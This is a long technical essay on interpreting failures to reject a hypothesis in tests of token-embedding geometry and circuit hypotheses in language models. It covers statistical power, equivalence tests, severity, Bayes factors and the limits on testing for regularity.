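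Robinson and colleagues had interpreted these three tokens differently in their 2024 paper. They plotted the tokens' curves and saw prominent "knees", or bends between straight segments, in all of them, including "#". They called this compelling evidence that the token subspace is a stratified manifold, a space made of pieces with different dimensions. Dey, Robinson and colleagues drew the same conclusion from a plot of these tokens in *Analyzing Large Language Model Behavior via Embedding Analysis* (2024), where they marked the changes in slope as boundaries between pieces.

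GPT-2's embeddings did not change between the papers, so the disagreement over "#" comes from how each paper decided what counts as a corner. In 2024 the researchers judged the curves by eye, which doesn't show how often a straight line with ordinary noise would appear to have a corner. Curry and colleagues also judged by eye for their coin-collecting network. They plotted eight curves, saw the slope fall and then rise again in four of them, and concluded that the fiber bundle hypothesis fails there. The curve for "$" has the same pattern, and the detector's result for it is not significant at the 0.001 level. Without p-values for the four curves, we can't tell whether they would be significant.

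## Why failing to reject tells so little

At almost every token in all four models, the test fails to reject both hypotheses. One might infer that the space around those tokens is regular, meaning that it has the smooth and fairly flat structure that the null hypothesis describes. The reasoning would go like this:

1. If the space around a token is regular, the test will almost certainly fail to reject.
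2. The test fails to reject at this token.
3. Therefore the space around this token is regular.

The first premise holds if the test is valid at α = 0.001, and the second is true of "#" in GPT-2. The conclusion still does not follow, because the test may also fail to reject when the space is irregular. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. For example, if nobody answers a shop's phone when it is closed, an unanswered call still doesn't show that the shop is closed, because the staff might be busy. To repair the argument about tokens, we would need to know that the test usually rejects when the space is irregular, and we cannot learn that from α.

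Medical researchers have often made the same mistake. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between two treatments, because a small trial can easily miss a difference that matters to patients.

### A disc with a line attached

The drawing pin shows how an irregular space can pass the test. Suppose the disc has a radius of 10 cm and a straight line 10 cm long rises from its middle. There are 100 tokens on each centimetre of the line and 100 on each square centimetre of the disc, and the test uses distances up to 3 cm. Token A is on the line, 1 cm above the disc. Token B is on the disc, 5 cm from the joint.

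Within 1 cm of A, all the tokens are on the line, and there are 200r of them within r cm. For larger r, there are 100(r + 1) tokens on the line and 100π(r² − 1) on the disc. There are 100πr² tokens within r cm of B, for r up to 3.

| Distance r (cm) | Tokens within r of A | Slope at A | Tokens within r of B | Slope at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 1 | 79 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 1 | 254 | 2 |
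| 1.5 | 643 | 2.43 | 707 | 2 |
| 2 | 1,242 | 2.18 | 1,257 | 2 |
| 3 | 2,913 | 2.04 | 2,827 | 2 |

At A, the slope jumps from 1 to about 3.6 as soon as the disc comes within range, then settles towards 2. With this many tokens, a good test should reject both hypotheses there. At B, the slope never changes, because the nearest point on the line is 5 cm away. The test would reject there only by a false alarm, even with a million more tokens.

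Failing to reject at B is correct because the disc is flat there, but it does not show that the whole pin is regular. Robinson and colleagues give a similar example, a line that widens into a strip. One token's curve breaks the pattern they expect of a fiber bundle. Another token's curve fits the pattern, but they warn that this does not show that the space is a fiber bundle.

A token can even sit on a singularity without causing a rejection. If three large sheets of paper are glued along a common edge and tokens are spread evenly over them, each sheet contributes a half-disc around a token on that edge, so the area within distance r is 3πr²/2. On logarithmic axes the slope is exactly 2, just as on a single flat sheet. The third half-disc makes the count 50% higher, but this only moves the curve up, and the test does not depend on the curve's height. Similarly, a token at the crossing of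 two straight lines causes no rejection because the slope is 1 at every distance. The test might still detect these singularities from other tokens nearby, but no amount of data would reveal them from the token at the singularity itself.

### How much a failure to reject shifts the odds

A failure to reject is not always worthless. By Bayes' rule, it changes the odds that the null hypothesis is true as follows:

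odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − α) / (1 − power).

The numerator is the probability of failing to reject if the null hypothesis is true, and the denominator is the probability of failing to reject if the alternative is true. The table shows the effect for α = 0.001. For the last column, we assume a 90% chance, before the test, that the space around the token was regular.

| Power | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the space is regular |
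|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 90.0% |
| 5% | 1.05 | 90.4% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 94.7% |
| 90% | 10 | 98.9% |

If a test has 5% power, a failure to reject is close to uninformative. With 90% power, it is good evidence for regularity, though not proof. A rejection can be informative even when power is low. For example, with 5% power and α = 0.001, a rejection would divide the odds of the null hypothesis by 50.

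Because power depends on the alternative, failing to reject can be informative about one irregularity but not another. At B, the power to detect a line attached 5 cm away equals α, so failing to reject leaves the odds of such a line unchanged. But a line attached 1 cm from B would add about 46 tokens between 1 cm and 1.1 cm away, where we would expect only 66 from the disc. A good test would probably detect that increase, so failing to reject at B is evidence against a line attached 1 cm away.

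For some null hypotheses, no test that controls its false alarm rate has useful power. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) tests whether a group of units in a neural network carries information about a target that the other units do not. It cites a theorem by Shah and Peters that limits such tests when the data have a continuous distribution. If the test keeps its false alarm rate at or below α for every distribution the null hypothesis allows, its power cannot exceed α against any alternative. Failing to reject could then never make the null hypothesis more likely. To get more power than that, researchers have to restrict the null hypothesis, just as a test for smooth surfaces has to set a minimum reach.

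More data can turn a failure to reject into a rejection. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compares a training method with four alternatives. In one noisy environment, its original test, with five training runs per method, did not reject the null hypothesis of no difference. A simulation based on the noise in those runs estimated the power at 0.33 if the alternatives' worst-case results were 1.5 times as large. At α = 0.05, failing to reject therefore multiplied the odds of no difference, compared with a difference of that size, by only 0.95/0.67, or about 1.4. With fifteen runs, the estimated power was 0.84, and the test rejected the null hypothesis for all four alternatives, with p below 0.002 each time.

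### What is known about the power of the token test

Robinson and colleagues give no power figures, so we cannot say which row of the odds table applies to a token such as "#". The closest they come is a demonstration in their 2024 paper, where they scattered random points over a shape built from a circular arc, a disc and a ball. Their method estimated the dimensions of the three parts correctly, and the joins between them produced clear bends in the curves. But they did not run a hypothesis test on the shape, so they did not measure how often one would detect the joins. Success with one, two and three dimensions is also weak evidence about GPT-2, where the median estimate at small radii is 389.

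Other researchers have reported power for tests of this general kind. *From Persistence to Survival* (2026) describes a test that distinguishes real features of a shape, such as loops, from features due to noise by comparing how quickly they disappear as the scale changes. In simulations based on a torus, with 200 samples per condition, the test always rejected when the two rates differed by a factor of 1.5 and never when they were equal. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) reports power for two tests of whether one variable still helps to predict another after accounting for an embedding. With 1,000 observations and an effect of size 0.1, the standard test had a power of 0.90, and a more cautious test, which allows for a stated amount of bias, had a power of 0.04. A failure to reject would therefore multiply the odds of the null hypothesis, against an effect of this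 size, almost tenfold with the standard test and leave them nearly unchanged with the cautious one. But in another experiment, where the embedding left out relevant information, the cautious test rejected a true null hypothesis only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the standard test.

Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, provides some indirect evidence about the token test. Quemy ran the released code on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens. At small radii, 82% of the tokens had an estimated dimension above 300, while at larger radii the median was 46. So for at least 32% of the tokens, the estimate fell from above 300 to 46 or less. A fall that steep should count against the manifold hypothesis, but the test rejected the hypothesis at only three of the 4,000 tokens.

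One possible explanation is that the slope falls gradually and the detector counts the decline as background. Part of the fall may also lie beyond the distances the test covers. In either case, the test can miss a very large change in the estimated dimension, so failing to reject does not show that the slope is constant.

### What lowers the power

The slope is hard to measure when a token has few close neighbours. Suppose the tokens are evenly spread, the slope doubles at the distance of a token's 20th neighbour, and the tester knows where this happens. The tester estimates the slope from all the distances between the 10th and 20th neighbours and compares it with the slope between the 20th and 40th. At α = 0.001, this comparison would detect the doubling only about 8% of the time. If the slope doubled at the 200th neighbour instead, comparing the 100th to 200th neighbours with the 200th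 to 400th would detect it about 99% of the time. A real test also has to find where the slope changes, which makes detection harder.

The strict significance level also greatly reduces the test's power. With the smaller bands, raising α from 0.001 to 0.05 would increase the power from about 8% to about 45%. Robinson and colleagues have a good reason to be strict, since they run the test at tens of thousands of tokens and a lenient threshold would produce thousands of false alarms. But the strict threshold makes each failure to reject less informative.

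High dimension makes some irregularities almost impossible to detect. A rise from one dimension to two doubles the slope, but a rise from 50 to 51 increases it by only 2%. To detect that 2% rise as reliably as a doubling in the larger bands, the tester would need about 1,200 times as many neighbours, extending to the 490,000th, but GPT-2 has only 50,257 tokens. The curve for "#" has a slope of about 53, so a piece of space with one extra dimension could begin close to "#" and tests of this kind would probably miss it.

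### The dimension of Llemma 7B

Llemma 7B has so little usable information at small radii that the estimate of its dimension is absurd. The current version of the token paper replaces the early figure of more than a million dimensions with 4,096, the highest value possible. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* states that no part of this model's token subspace has more than 14 dimensions.

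The 2024 paper suggests why these figures are so far apart. Robinson and colleagues plotted the curves of two Llemma tokens and found that, for each, roughly the nearest 100 tokens were all at the same distance. They thought this was probably an artefact, possibly due to rounding, and left those neighbours out. The median dimension for tokens without digits then came to 10.5. A typical token in Mistral 7B had a similar group of about 150 neighbours. A hundred neighbours at the same distance provide little more information than one about how the count grows with radius, because the count jumps from zero to 100 in a single step. The data at small radii are therefore sparse despite the many tokens.

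Quemy found another cause of near-ties in GPT-2 and several other models. Some tokens have unusually short embeddings, so they lie near the origin. In a space of many dimensions, two typical embeddings of length ρ are almost perpendicular, which puts them about 1.41ρ apart. A token near the origin is only about ρ from each. The nearest neighbours of a typical token are therefore these tokens near the origin, all at nearly equal distances, which makes the curve very steep. When Quemy removed the shortest tenth of GPT-2's embeddings and reran the released code, the median dimension at small radii fell from 507 to 41. The same could be true of Llemma 7B, which Quemy did not examine.

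The test at small radii does not reject the fiber bundle hypothesis for any of Llemma's 32,016 tokens. This result would be unsurprising if the space were regular everywhere, but the test could easily miss irregularities too, because a curve that is nearly vertical at small radii gives the detector little information.

### Why the results cannot supply the missing power

Calculating power after the test, by assuming that the true effect is exactly as large as the observed one, does not help. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) showed that power calculated this way depends only on the p-value and the significance level, so it adds no new information.

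A one-sided test for an increase, with a normally distributed statistic, illustrates this. At α = 0.001, a p-value of exactly 0.001 gives a calculated power of 50%. A p-value of 0.002 gives about 42%, one of 0.05 gives about 7%, and one of 0.5 gives 0.1%. Every failure to reject therefore has a calculated power below 50%, whatever the test's true power.

Power calculated from the observed effect is also misleading when researchers use it to judge how well a failure to reject supports the null hypothesis. They would regard p = 0.002 as better support than p = 0.5 because the calculated power is higher, even though data with p = 0.002 fit the null hypothesis much worse. A power calculation is useful only if it starts from an effect chosen independently of the observed one. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* does this with its 1.5-fold difference.

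### Where researchers draw the inference anyway

The first version of the token paper concluded that token subspaces look "mostly, but not entirely" like fiber bundles. Robinson and colleagues had good reason to say "not entirely" if their rejections were sound. But the only support for "mostly" was that the test did not reject for most tokens, and a low-power test would give that result even if most tokens were in irregular regions. The abstract of the published paper does not repeat the phrase.

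Curry and colleagues make a similar inference about their coin-collecting network. For three of the eight images whose curves they plotted, the slope changed only slightly, if at all. They took this to imply that these images are "likely to be situated in the bulk" of the space, away from where pieces of different dimensions meet. But a token on the edge where three sheets meet would also have a straight curve. Curry and colleagues also present a theorem that spaces made of pieces with different dimensions can produce a wide range of curves, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring the shape of a space from a single curve. They could have said only that these three curves show no sign of a join.

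*Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (Quigley, 2026) reports such results more carefully. It compares two well-known sets of word embeddings with random clouds of points that have the same covariance, which means roughly the same spread in each direction. One statistic is a ratio that is low when points are arranged like the tips of a branching tree. After all the embeddings were scaled to the same length, this ratio was within two standard deviations of the average for the random clouds, less than the three that the study requires. Quigley describes such a statistic as indistinguishable from one that depends on covariance alone "in these data and at the power of this test". The ratio was still below that average in every comparison that used individual words, and Quigley leaves open whether a test that pooled several independent samples would find a tree-like structure.

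A failure to reject is not enough to support an estimate of dimension. On their conference poster, Robinson and colleagues describe their dimension estimates as coming from tokens for which the test did not reject the manifold hypothesis, but in the paper's caption they describe them as coming from all tokens. The medians are nearly the same either way, because the test rejects the hypothesis for so few tokens, but readers of the poster could conclude that the remaining tokens passed a check and so have a well-defined dimension. Without further assumptions, we can say only that the curve for "#" has a slope of about 53. If we assume that the space around "#" is regular, we can also say that it has about 53 dimensions, but the test does not establish that regularity.

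Robinson and colleagues rely on these estimates more heavily in their Theorem 2, which gives conditions under which singularities in the token subspace carry over into a language model's output. The theorem requires a manifold that contains the whole token subspace and has fewer than half as many dimensions as the embedding space. They check the dimension requirement with each model's median estimate. At small radii, GPT-2 narrowly fails, because its estimate is 389 and half of its 768 embedding dimensions is 384. Llemma 7B also fails if its token subspace has dimension 4,096, but would easily pass with the 2024 estimate of 10.5.

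The median is the wrong number to use here. A manifold that contains the whole subspace needs at least as many dimensions as the subspace's highest-dimensional part, and half the tokens have dimension estimates above the median. Failing to reject at those tokens does not lower the number of dimensions needed.

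## How a failure to reject could be made into evidence

A failure to reject can support regularity if we also know how the test behaves when the space is irregular. Alternatively, we can replace the test with one designed to support regularity. We can compare the main ways to get evidence for regularity using one hypothetical result.

Suppose we estimate the slope of a token's volume-growth curve as 50 between its 100th and 200th neighbours, and as 55 between its 200th and 400th. The second estimate is 10% higher. If the tokens are evenly spread, the two estimates have standard errors of about 10% and 7%, and their ratio has a standard error of about 12%. If the true slope were constant, chance would produce a change at least this large 44% of the time, so a test at α = 0.001 fails to reject. The calculations for this example treat the logarithm of the ratio as normally distributed.

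### Planting irregularities of known size

The most direct way to measure power is to run the test on artificial data that contain a known irregularity. For GPT-2, a researcher could do this in three steps:

1. Scatter 50,257 random points over a smooth shape of known reach in 768 dimensions, and run the whole test many times with fresh points. The share of runs that reject at a chosen place estimates the false alarm rate.
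2. Attach an irregularity at a known distance from that place, such as a piece with more dimensions, and run the test again. The share of runs that reject now estimates the power.
3. Vary the size, kind and distance of the irregularity.

Two hundred runs would be enough to estimate a power of about 80% to within six percentage points. Checking the false alarm rate requires more runs. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.001, we would need about 3,000 runs with no false alarms.

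In the invented example we can calculate the power instead. The test would detect a 75% rise in slope 90% of the time, a 50% rise about half the time, and a 10% rise only 0.6% of the time. Failing to reject is therefore good evidence against a 75% rise between those distances but almost no evidence against a 10% rise. These figures again assume that the tester knows where the slope might change.

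Researchers already run checks of this kind on other methods. *Is your uncertainty map wrong, or is its target?* (2026) takes an estimator intended for medical images, whose true geometry nobody knows, and tests it on a circle and a curved surface placed in 1,024 dimensions. The network design and training recipe stay the same, so only the geometry differs. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) measures volume, curvature and reach in sets of artificial images that vary in a few known ways. One set lies in 4,096 dimensions, the same number as Mistral 7B's embeddings. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) mixes eight types of manifold, including spheres and Möbius strips, to see whether a method for splitting a network's activity into features can recover them. These shapes are smooth, so they would suit the first step. For the second step, Curry and colleagues'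 theorem implies that a tester could find an irregular shape to match almost any volume-growth curve.

The planted shapes should have about as many dimensions as the token subspace seems to have, which makes the task much harder. In *Effective Estimation of the Dimension of a Manifold from Random Samples*, Grillet and Souto (2022) calculated how many points are enough to find the dimension of a smooth shape correctly 90% of the time if its reach is at least 1. For a four-dimensional torus, the product of four circles of radius 1, their guarantee requires 18,262 points. For the five-dimensional version, their formula gives about 118,000, more than twice GPT-2's vocabulary. Their less cautious rule of thumb gives about 12,600 points in five dimensions and 88,000 in six. Finding an exact dimension is a different task from noticing a change in slope, but these figures show why success on Robinson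 and colleagues' two-dimensional strip is little evidence that the test would work at "#", where the slope is about 53.

The main objection to planting is that it measures a test's power only against the irregularities the researcher chose to plant, on a background that may be more regular than real embeddings. For example, artificial points would not include GPT-2's unusually short embeddings unless the researcher added them. Moving some tokens within the real embedding matrix would keep such features, but then the researcher would not know whether the background was already irregular.

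### Equivalence tests

The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the slope changes by at least some amount δ, so rejecting it is evidence that any change is smaller than δ. The usual version runs two one-sided tests, one with the null hypothesis that the slope rises by at least δ and one with the null hypothesis that it falls by at least δ, and rejects only if both tests reject. At α = 0.05, this is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −δ and δ.

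In the example, the ratio of the slopes is 1.10, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.35. If δ is a factor of 1.5, the limits are 0.67 and 1.5. The interval lies between them, so we can reject the hypothesis of a change that large or larger. If δ is a factor of 1.25, the limits are 0.80 and 1.25. The interval extends past 1.25, so we can't exclude a change of that size.

In an equivalence test, a stricter significance level makes regularity harder to establish. At α = 0.001, the matching 99.8% interval runs from 0.75 to 1.61, so the same data no longer exclude a change by a factor of 1.5. Even if the true slope were exactly constant, the test would reject a change of that size only 17% of the time at this level, compared with 90% at α = 0.05.

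To cover all distances below the assumed reach, we would have to reject a large change at every one of them. We would not need to correct for multiple testing, because a false claim of constancy requires a false rejection at the distance where the slope does change. But each additional distance adds a test that might fail to reject, and one such failure would prevent us from claiming constancy over the whole range.

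The main objection is that someone has to choose δ, and geometry provides no natural value. On a smooth 50-dimensional sphere, the slope falls from 50 to about 35 at the reach, so a δ smaller than a factor of about 1.4 would count some regular spaces as irregular. But a token on an edge where three sheets meet has a constant slope, so it could pass with any δ given enough data. An equivalence test can show that a curve is nearly straight, but concluding that the space is regular requires a separate argument.

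### Severity

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science, and Aris Spanos, an econometrician, proposed interpreting a test in light of its actual result. In their view, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have produced a less favourable result if the claim were false.

After a failure to reject, we can assess the severity of claims of the form "the slope rises by less than γ". The severity of such a claim is the probability of observing a larger rise than we did if the true rise were exactly γ. The table compares two tokens with observed rises of 10% and 40%. The test fails to reject at α = 0.001 for both, with p-values of 0.44 and 0.006.

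| γ | Power against a rise of γ | Severity of "less than γ" after a 10% rise | Severity of "less than γ" after a 40% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 25% | 7% | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 75% | 90% | 0.9999 | 0.97 |

Power is the same for both tokens because it depends only on the threshold for rejection, whereas severity also depends on how far the result was from that threshold. An observed rise of 10% gives us good grounds to say that the true rise is below 50%, but an observed rise of 40% gives much weaker grounds. Power calculated from the observed effect would rank the two tokens in the opposite order.

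Severity arguably adds little to a confidence interval. In the example, the claim that the slope rises by less than 35% has a severity of 0.95, and a factor of 1.35 is also the upper end of the 90% interval. Mayo and Spanos mainly give a reason to report which changes the data exclude, instead of only whether the test rejected the null hypothesis.

Severity depends on the probabilities of results that did not occur, which is a more serious problem for the token test. If tokens are packed more densely in some regions than in others, the standard error of 12% and every figure in the table are wrong. Severity, like a p-value, is not the probability that a claim is true.

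### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses:

Bayes factor = P(data | regular) / P(data | irregular).

A Bayes factor multiplies the odds of regularity, as (1 − α) / (1 − power) does after a failure to reject, but it is calculated from the observed slopes and not only from the outcome of the test. Unlike a p-value, it can provide direct evidence for the null hypothesis.

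To calculate the denominator, we have to state an alternative. In the example, the data are about 18 times as probable with a constant slope as with a true rise of 50%. If the alternative is a true rise of 10%, the Bayes factor is 0.74, which slightly favours the rise. We rarely know the size in advance, so we usually choose an alternative that assigns probabilities to many possible sizes. Suppose that, under the alternative, the logarithm of the ratio has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s.

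| s | Typical change in slope | Bayes factor in favour of a constant slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | by a factor of 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | by a factor of 1.65 | 3.2 |
| 2 | by a factor of 7.4 | 12 |

The same data can provide almost no support or fairly strong support for a constant slope, depending on s. The support is strongest for a researcher who expects irregularities to cause enormous changes, because a rise of only 10% would be surprising under that expectation. This sensitivity is the main objection to Bayes factors here. Reporting results for a range of values of s would at least let readers see how much the support depends on it.

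For some alternatives, no choice of s would work. At an edge where three sheets meet, the slope is the same as on a single sheet, so a Bayes factor based on the slope is 1 however much data we collect at that token. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which recommends Bayesian methods for explanations of neural networks, makes the general point that if several explanations fit the data equally well, the probability remains spread across them.

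### What the choice of null hypothesis decides

With too little data, almost any test fails to reject its null hypothesis. The token test's null hypothesis is regularity, so the test will usually fail to reject regularity when the vocabulary is small or the curve is noisy. An equivalence test takes a large change of slope as its null hypothesis, so the same weak data would usually fail to rule out a large change.

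Researchers who want to demonstrate a claim should therefore put its opposite in the null hypothesis. Robinson and colleagues want to demonstrate irregularity, so regularity is a suitable null hypothesis for them. Someone who wants to show that the space around "#" is regular needs a different test, even if it uses the same distances.

### Tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used both arrangements in a single study. A circuit is a small subnetwork that supposedly performs a particular task within a model. It keeps only some of the connections between the model's processing units. To run a circuit alone, the researchers replaced the signals along the missing connections, either with zeros or with signals from a similar prompt that lacked the key information. They tested six circuits:

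- Two synthetic circuits came from a compiler that builds a known procedure into a model. One model reverses a sequence, and the other calculates what proportion of the tokens are "x".
- The Induction circuit continues a repeated sequence. After "Dursley" has appeared once, for example, it completes "Durs" with "ley".
- The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 works out that John gave the apple to Mary, when a sentence has named them both.
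- The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2, makes a war that began in 1973 end in a later year.
- The Docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Outcome that favours the circuit | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outperforms the full model on 40% to 60% of examples | failure to reject | rejects for all four discovered circuits |
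| Independence | The model's score without the circuit is unrelated to its full score | failure to reject | fails to reject for the synthetic and Induction circuits; rejects for the other three |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection has more effect than removing an irrelevant one over 90% of the time | failure to reject for every connection | fails to reject for the synthetic and Induction circuits; rejects for indirect object and greater-than; conflicting reports for Docstring |
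| Sufficiency | The circuit matches the full model better than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | rejection | rejects for all four discovered circuits, but against random circuits of different sizes |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | rejection | rejects for all four against random circuits from the rest of the model; for all but Docstring against random circuits from the whole model |

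The equivalence test's name is misleading because equivalence is its null hypothesis, so a bad circuit could pass if there were few examples. If a circuit outperformed the model on two examples out of ten, the p-value would be about 0.18 and the test would fail to reject equivalence. With 20 out of 100, the p-value would be below 0.0001. The test rejected equivalence for all four discovered circuits, which outperformed the model on only 3% to 24% of examples. The two synthetic circuits perform identically to their models, so Shi and colleagues count them as passing, although the test cannot be applied to exact ties.

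The Induction circuit's success in the independence test is harder to interpret. Its p-value is 0.67, while the indirect object and Docstring circuits both have p-values of 0.01, yet the measured dependence rounds to 0.001 for all three. These measurements are not strictly comparable across tasks, but the Induction circuit may have passed partly because the test had less power on its task. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real differences.

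The minimality test divides the significance level by the number of connections tested. This keeps false rejections rare, but it makes each unnecessary connection harder to detect in a larger circuit. The Docstring circuit is minimal according to the main text, but according to an appendix it fails the test, and fewer than half of its connections differ significantly from irrelevant ones. The caption of the table summarising these results also swaps the meanings of the ticks and crosses.

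The sufficiency and partial necessity tests put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the circuit. The sufficiency test rejects at α = 0.05 only if the circuit does better than at least 96 of 100 random circuits. With only 20 random circuits, the p-value would be 0.12 even if the circuit beat all of them, so a circuit can't pass with too little data. The indirect object and greater-than circuits passed against random circuits 90% as large as the full model, and the Induction and Docstring circuits passed against random circuits 30% as large.

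These rejections support modest claims. A circuit can outperform random circuits and still contain many unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections without worsening its match to the model. They also found that replacing the signals in the whole model sometimes did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit, which makes damage an unreliable measure of importance. The stronger claims, that a circuit matches the model and contains everything relevant, depend on failures to reject in tests whose power is unknown.

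Later work has raised concerns about what such tests leave out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats Shi and colleagues' work as the closest existing example of the testing it recommends, and proposes a wider choice of null hypotheses, including comparisons with randomised networks. It also warns that several incompatible circuits can explain the same behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) objects that standard methods average over all the examples of a task and return one circuit, without testing whether the model uses one mechanism for all of them. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does use equivalence tests in which the null hypothesis is that the difference is large, including to compare circuits across models.

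### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Some claims can't be tested even with a well-chosen null hypothesis. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, considered the number of modes, or local peaks, in an unknown distribution. Data can justify saying with 95% confidence that the distribution has at least three modes, but without further assumptions they generally can't justify saying that it has at most three.

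To find the lower bound on the number of modes, we consider every distribution that the data do not exclude at the chosen confidence level. If all of them have at least three modes, we can conclude at that confidence level that the true distribution does too. Such a bound is possible because a small change to a distribution cannot remove a large enough mode. There is no matching upper bound, because we could add a thousand tiny peaks to any of these distributions and it would fit the data almost equally well.

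An upper bound becomes possible if we assume that the peaks have a minimum size. Bauer, Munk and colleagues (2014), in *Persistence Barcodes versus Kolmogorov Signatures*, studied peaks in a noisy signal. If each real peak has at least size ε, on a scale that takes account of both height and width, their method finds the correct number with probability at least

1 − 2 exp(−ε²n / (8ν + 4κε)),

where n is the number of measurements and ν and κ describe the noise. For normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, we can set both constants to 1. If ε is 0.1, the guarantee is then 99.5% with 5,000 measurements but only 39% with 1,000. Halving the minimum size requires about four times as many measurements for the same guarantee.

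*Almost sure classification of densities* (Devroye and Lugosi, 2002) proves that a procedure can determine whether a distribution has a single mode. This doesn't contradict Donoho, because the procedure only has to meet a weaker standard. It may revise its answer as data arrive, as long as it eventually stops making mistakes. Nobody can tell when the last mistake has occurred, so the result doesn't provide an error rate for a fixed sample such as GPT-2's vocabulary.

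Their work shows why a numerical limit helps. One measure of how concentrated a distribution is is the integral of its squared density. By their standard, one can determine whether this integral is below a given limit, but not whether it is finite. Similarly, specifying a minimum reach makes smoothness testable, which it is not on its own.

### When valid tests have no power

Shah and Peters prove a stronger limit on tests of conditional independence in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018). Two quantities X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once we know Z, learning X tells us nothing more about Y. For continuous data, no test that is valid for every conditionally independent distribution has power above α.

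Suppose that children's test scores and shoe sizes are related even among children of the same age. We could alter each child's recorded age by less than a billionth of a second, so that its distant decimal places encode the child's test score. The exact altered age would then determine the score, so shoe size would add no information about it, and the two would be conditionally independent given the altered age. But the altered data would look almost the same as the original data, so a test that usually rejected for the original data would also usually reject for the altered data, where a rejection is a false alarm. A test can avoid such false alarms only by giving up power against the original distribution.

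Shah and Peters's generalised covariance measure excludes such possibilities by assumption. It predicts X and Y from Z and tests whether the prediction errors are correlated. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* explains that the test is valid only if the predictions are accurate enough, and that it has power only against dependence that leaves the errors correlated on average.

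### How far a minimum reach helps

A null hypothesis of smoothness that sets no minimum reach has the same weakness as conditional independence, because it includes distributions that look almost exactly like the irregular ones. *Universally consistent estimation of the reach* (Cholaquidis, Fraiman and Moreno, 2021) proves a version of this weakness for shapes with as many dimensions as the space around them, where no method can reliably determine from a sample whether the reach is zero, even as the sample grows. Cutting a tiny cone-shaped notch from the inside of a shape with positive reach makes the reach zero and hardly changes the distribution. Any shape with zero reach also has almost the same distribution as some shape with positive reach.

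The theorem doesn't directly cover a token subspace with fewer dimensions than the embedding space, but we can cut a tiny notch from such a shape too. Suppose we cut a notch containing one ten-millionth of the probability from a smooth space. There is a 99.5% chance that a sample of 50,257 tokens from the original space would have no tokens in that notch. The data would then be the same with or without the notch, so any given test's chance of rejecting can differ by at most about half a percentage point between the two spaces.

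Requiring smooth spaces to have a minimum reach excludes extremely contorted ones from the null hypothesis, but the alternative still includes spaces with arbitrarily small notches. Suppose the null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that there is an irregularity of any size near the token. If the test's false alarm rate is at most α for every irregular space, then its probability of concluding that a smooth space is regular is also at most α, because we can make a notch so small that it barely changes the data. This is Shah and Peters's limit with irregularity as the null hypothesis. We could avoid it by assuming that the true space has at least the minimum reach, but that would assume there are no irregularities.

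Estimating the reach from the data does not solve this either. Cholaquidis and colleagues give an estimate that is at least as large as the true reach when the sample is large enough, provided that the true reach is positive. In simulations with a ring whose reach was 0.25, the average estimate was 0.262 with 500 points and 0.255 with 1,500. Such an estimate helps to establish an upper bound on the reach, but regularity requires a lower bound. Aamari and colleagues noted that a lower bound would be of practical interest, but left open how to construct confidence intervals that could provide one.

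Tamai's test can support a positive conclusion because it also limits the shape's dimension, the degree of its equations and how close they come to describing a singular shape. When the test succeeds, it returns a specific manifold near the data. But like Fefferman and colleagues' test, it uses an average squared distance, so it can miss a small irregularity.

To conclude that there is no irregularity near a token, we therefore need a minimum size for irregularities as well as a minimum reach. The number of tokens limits how small that size can be. If an irregularity would contain three tokens on average, there is a 5% chance that it contains none, and no test could then detect it from the tokens' positions. An average of about seven tokens would lower that chance to 0.1%. Even then, those tokens would have to change the curve around "#" enough to stand out from the noise. We could measure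 how often they do by planting irregularities of that size.

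## What a rejection contradicts, and how many rejections chance would produce

It is tempting to think that a corner in a volume-growth curve shows the space to be irregular, because a regular space would give a straight curve. But the test predicts a curve without significant corners only by combining several assumptions:

- The space near the token is smooth and, under the manifold hypothesis, has no edges.
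- Its reach is greater than the distances tested.
- The tokens are an independent random sample, spread evenly over the space.
- The p-values are valid, so noise alone gives a p-value of 0.001 or less at most once in a thousand tests.

A rejection is evidence that at least one of these assumptions is false, but it does not identify which one. *Exploring Singularities in point clouds with the graph Laplacian* (2023), which develops a different test for singularities, makes the same point about its own rejections. In the drawing pin, smoothness fails where the line meets the disc, and the slope rises there, which can cause a rejection. The other assumptions can fail and cause a rejection even in a space with no singularity.

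### Uneven density on a smooth space

*On boundary detection* (Aaron and Cholaquidis, 2016) describes a test for edges that checks whether a point's nearest neighbours lie mostly to one side, as they do at the end of a line. A circle has no ends, but if points are three times as dense on one half as on the other, points near where the density changes have most of their neighbours on the dense side. With enough data, the test is then certain to wrongly report an edge.

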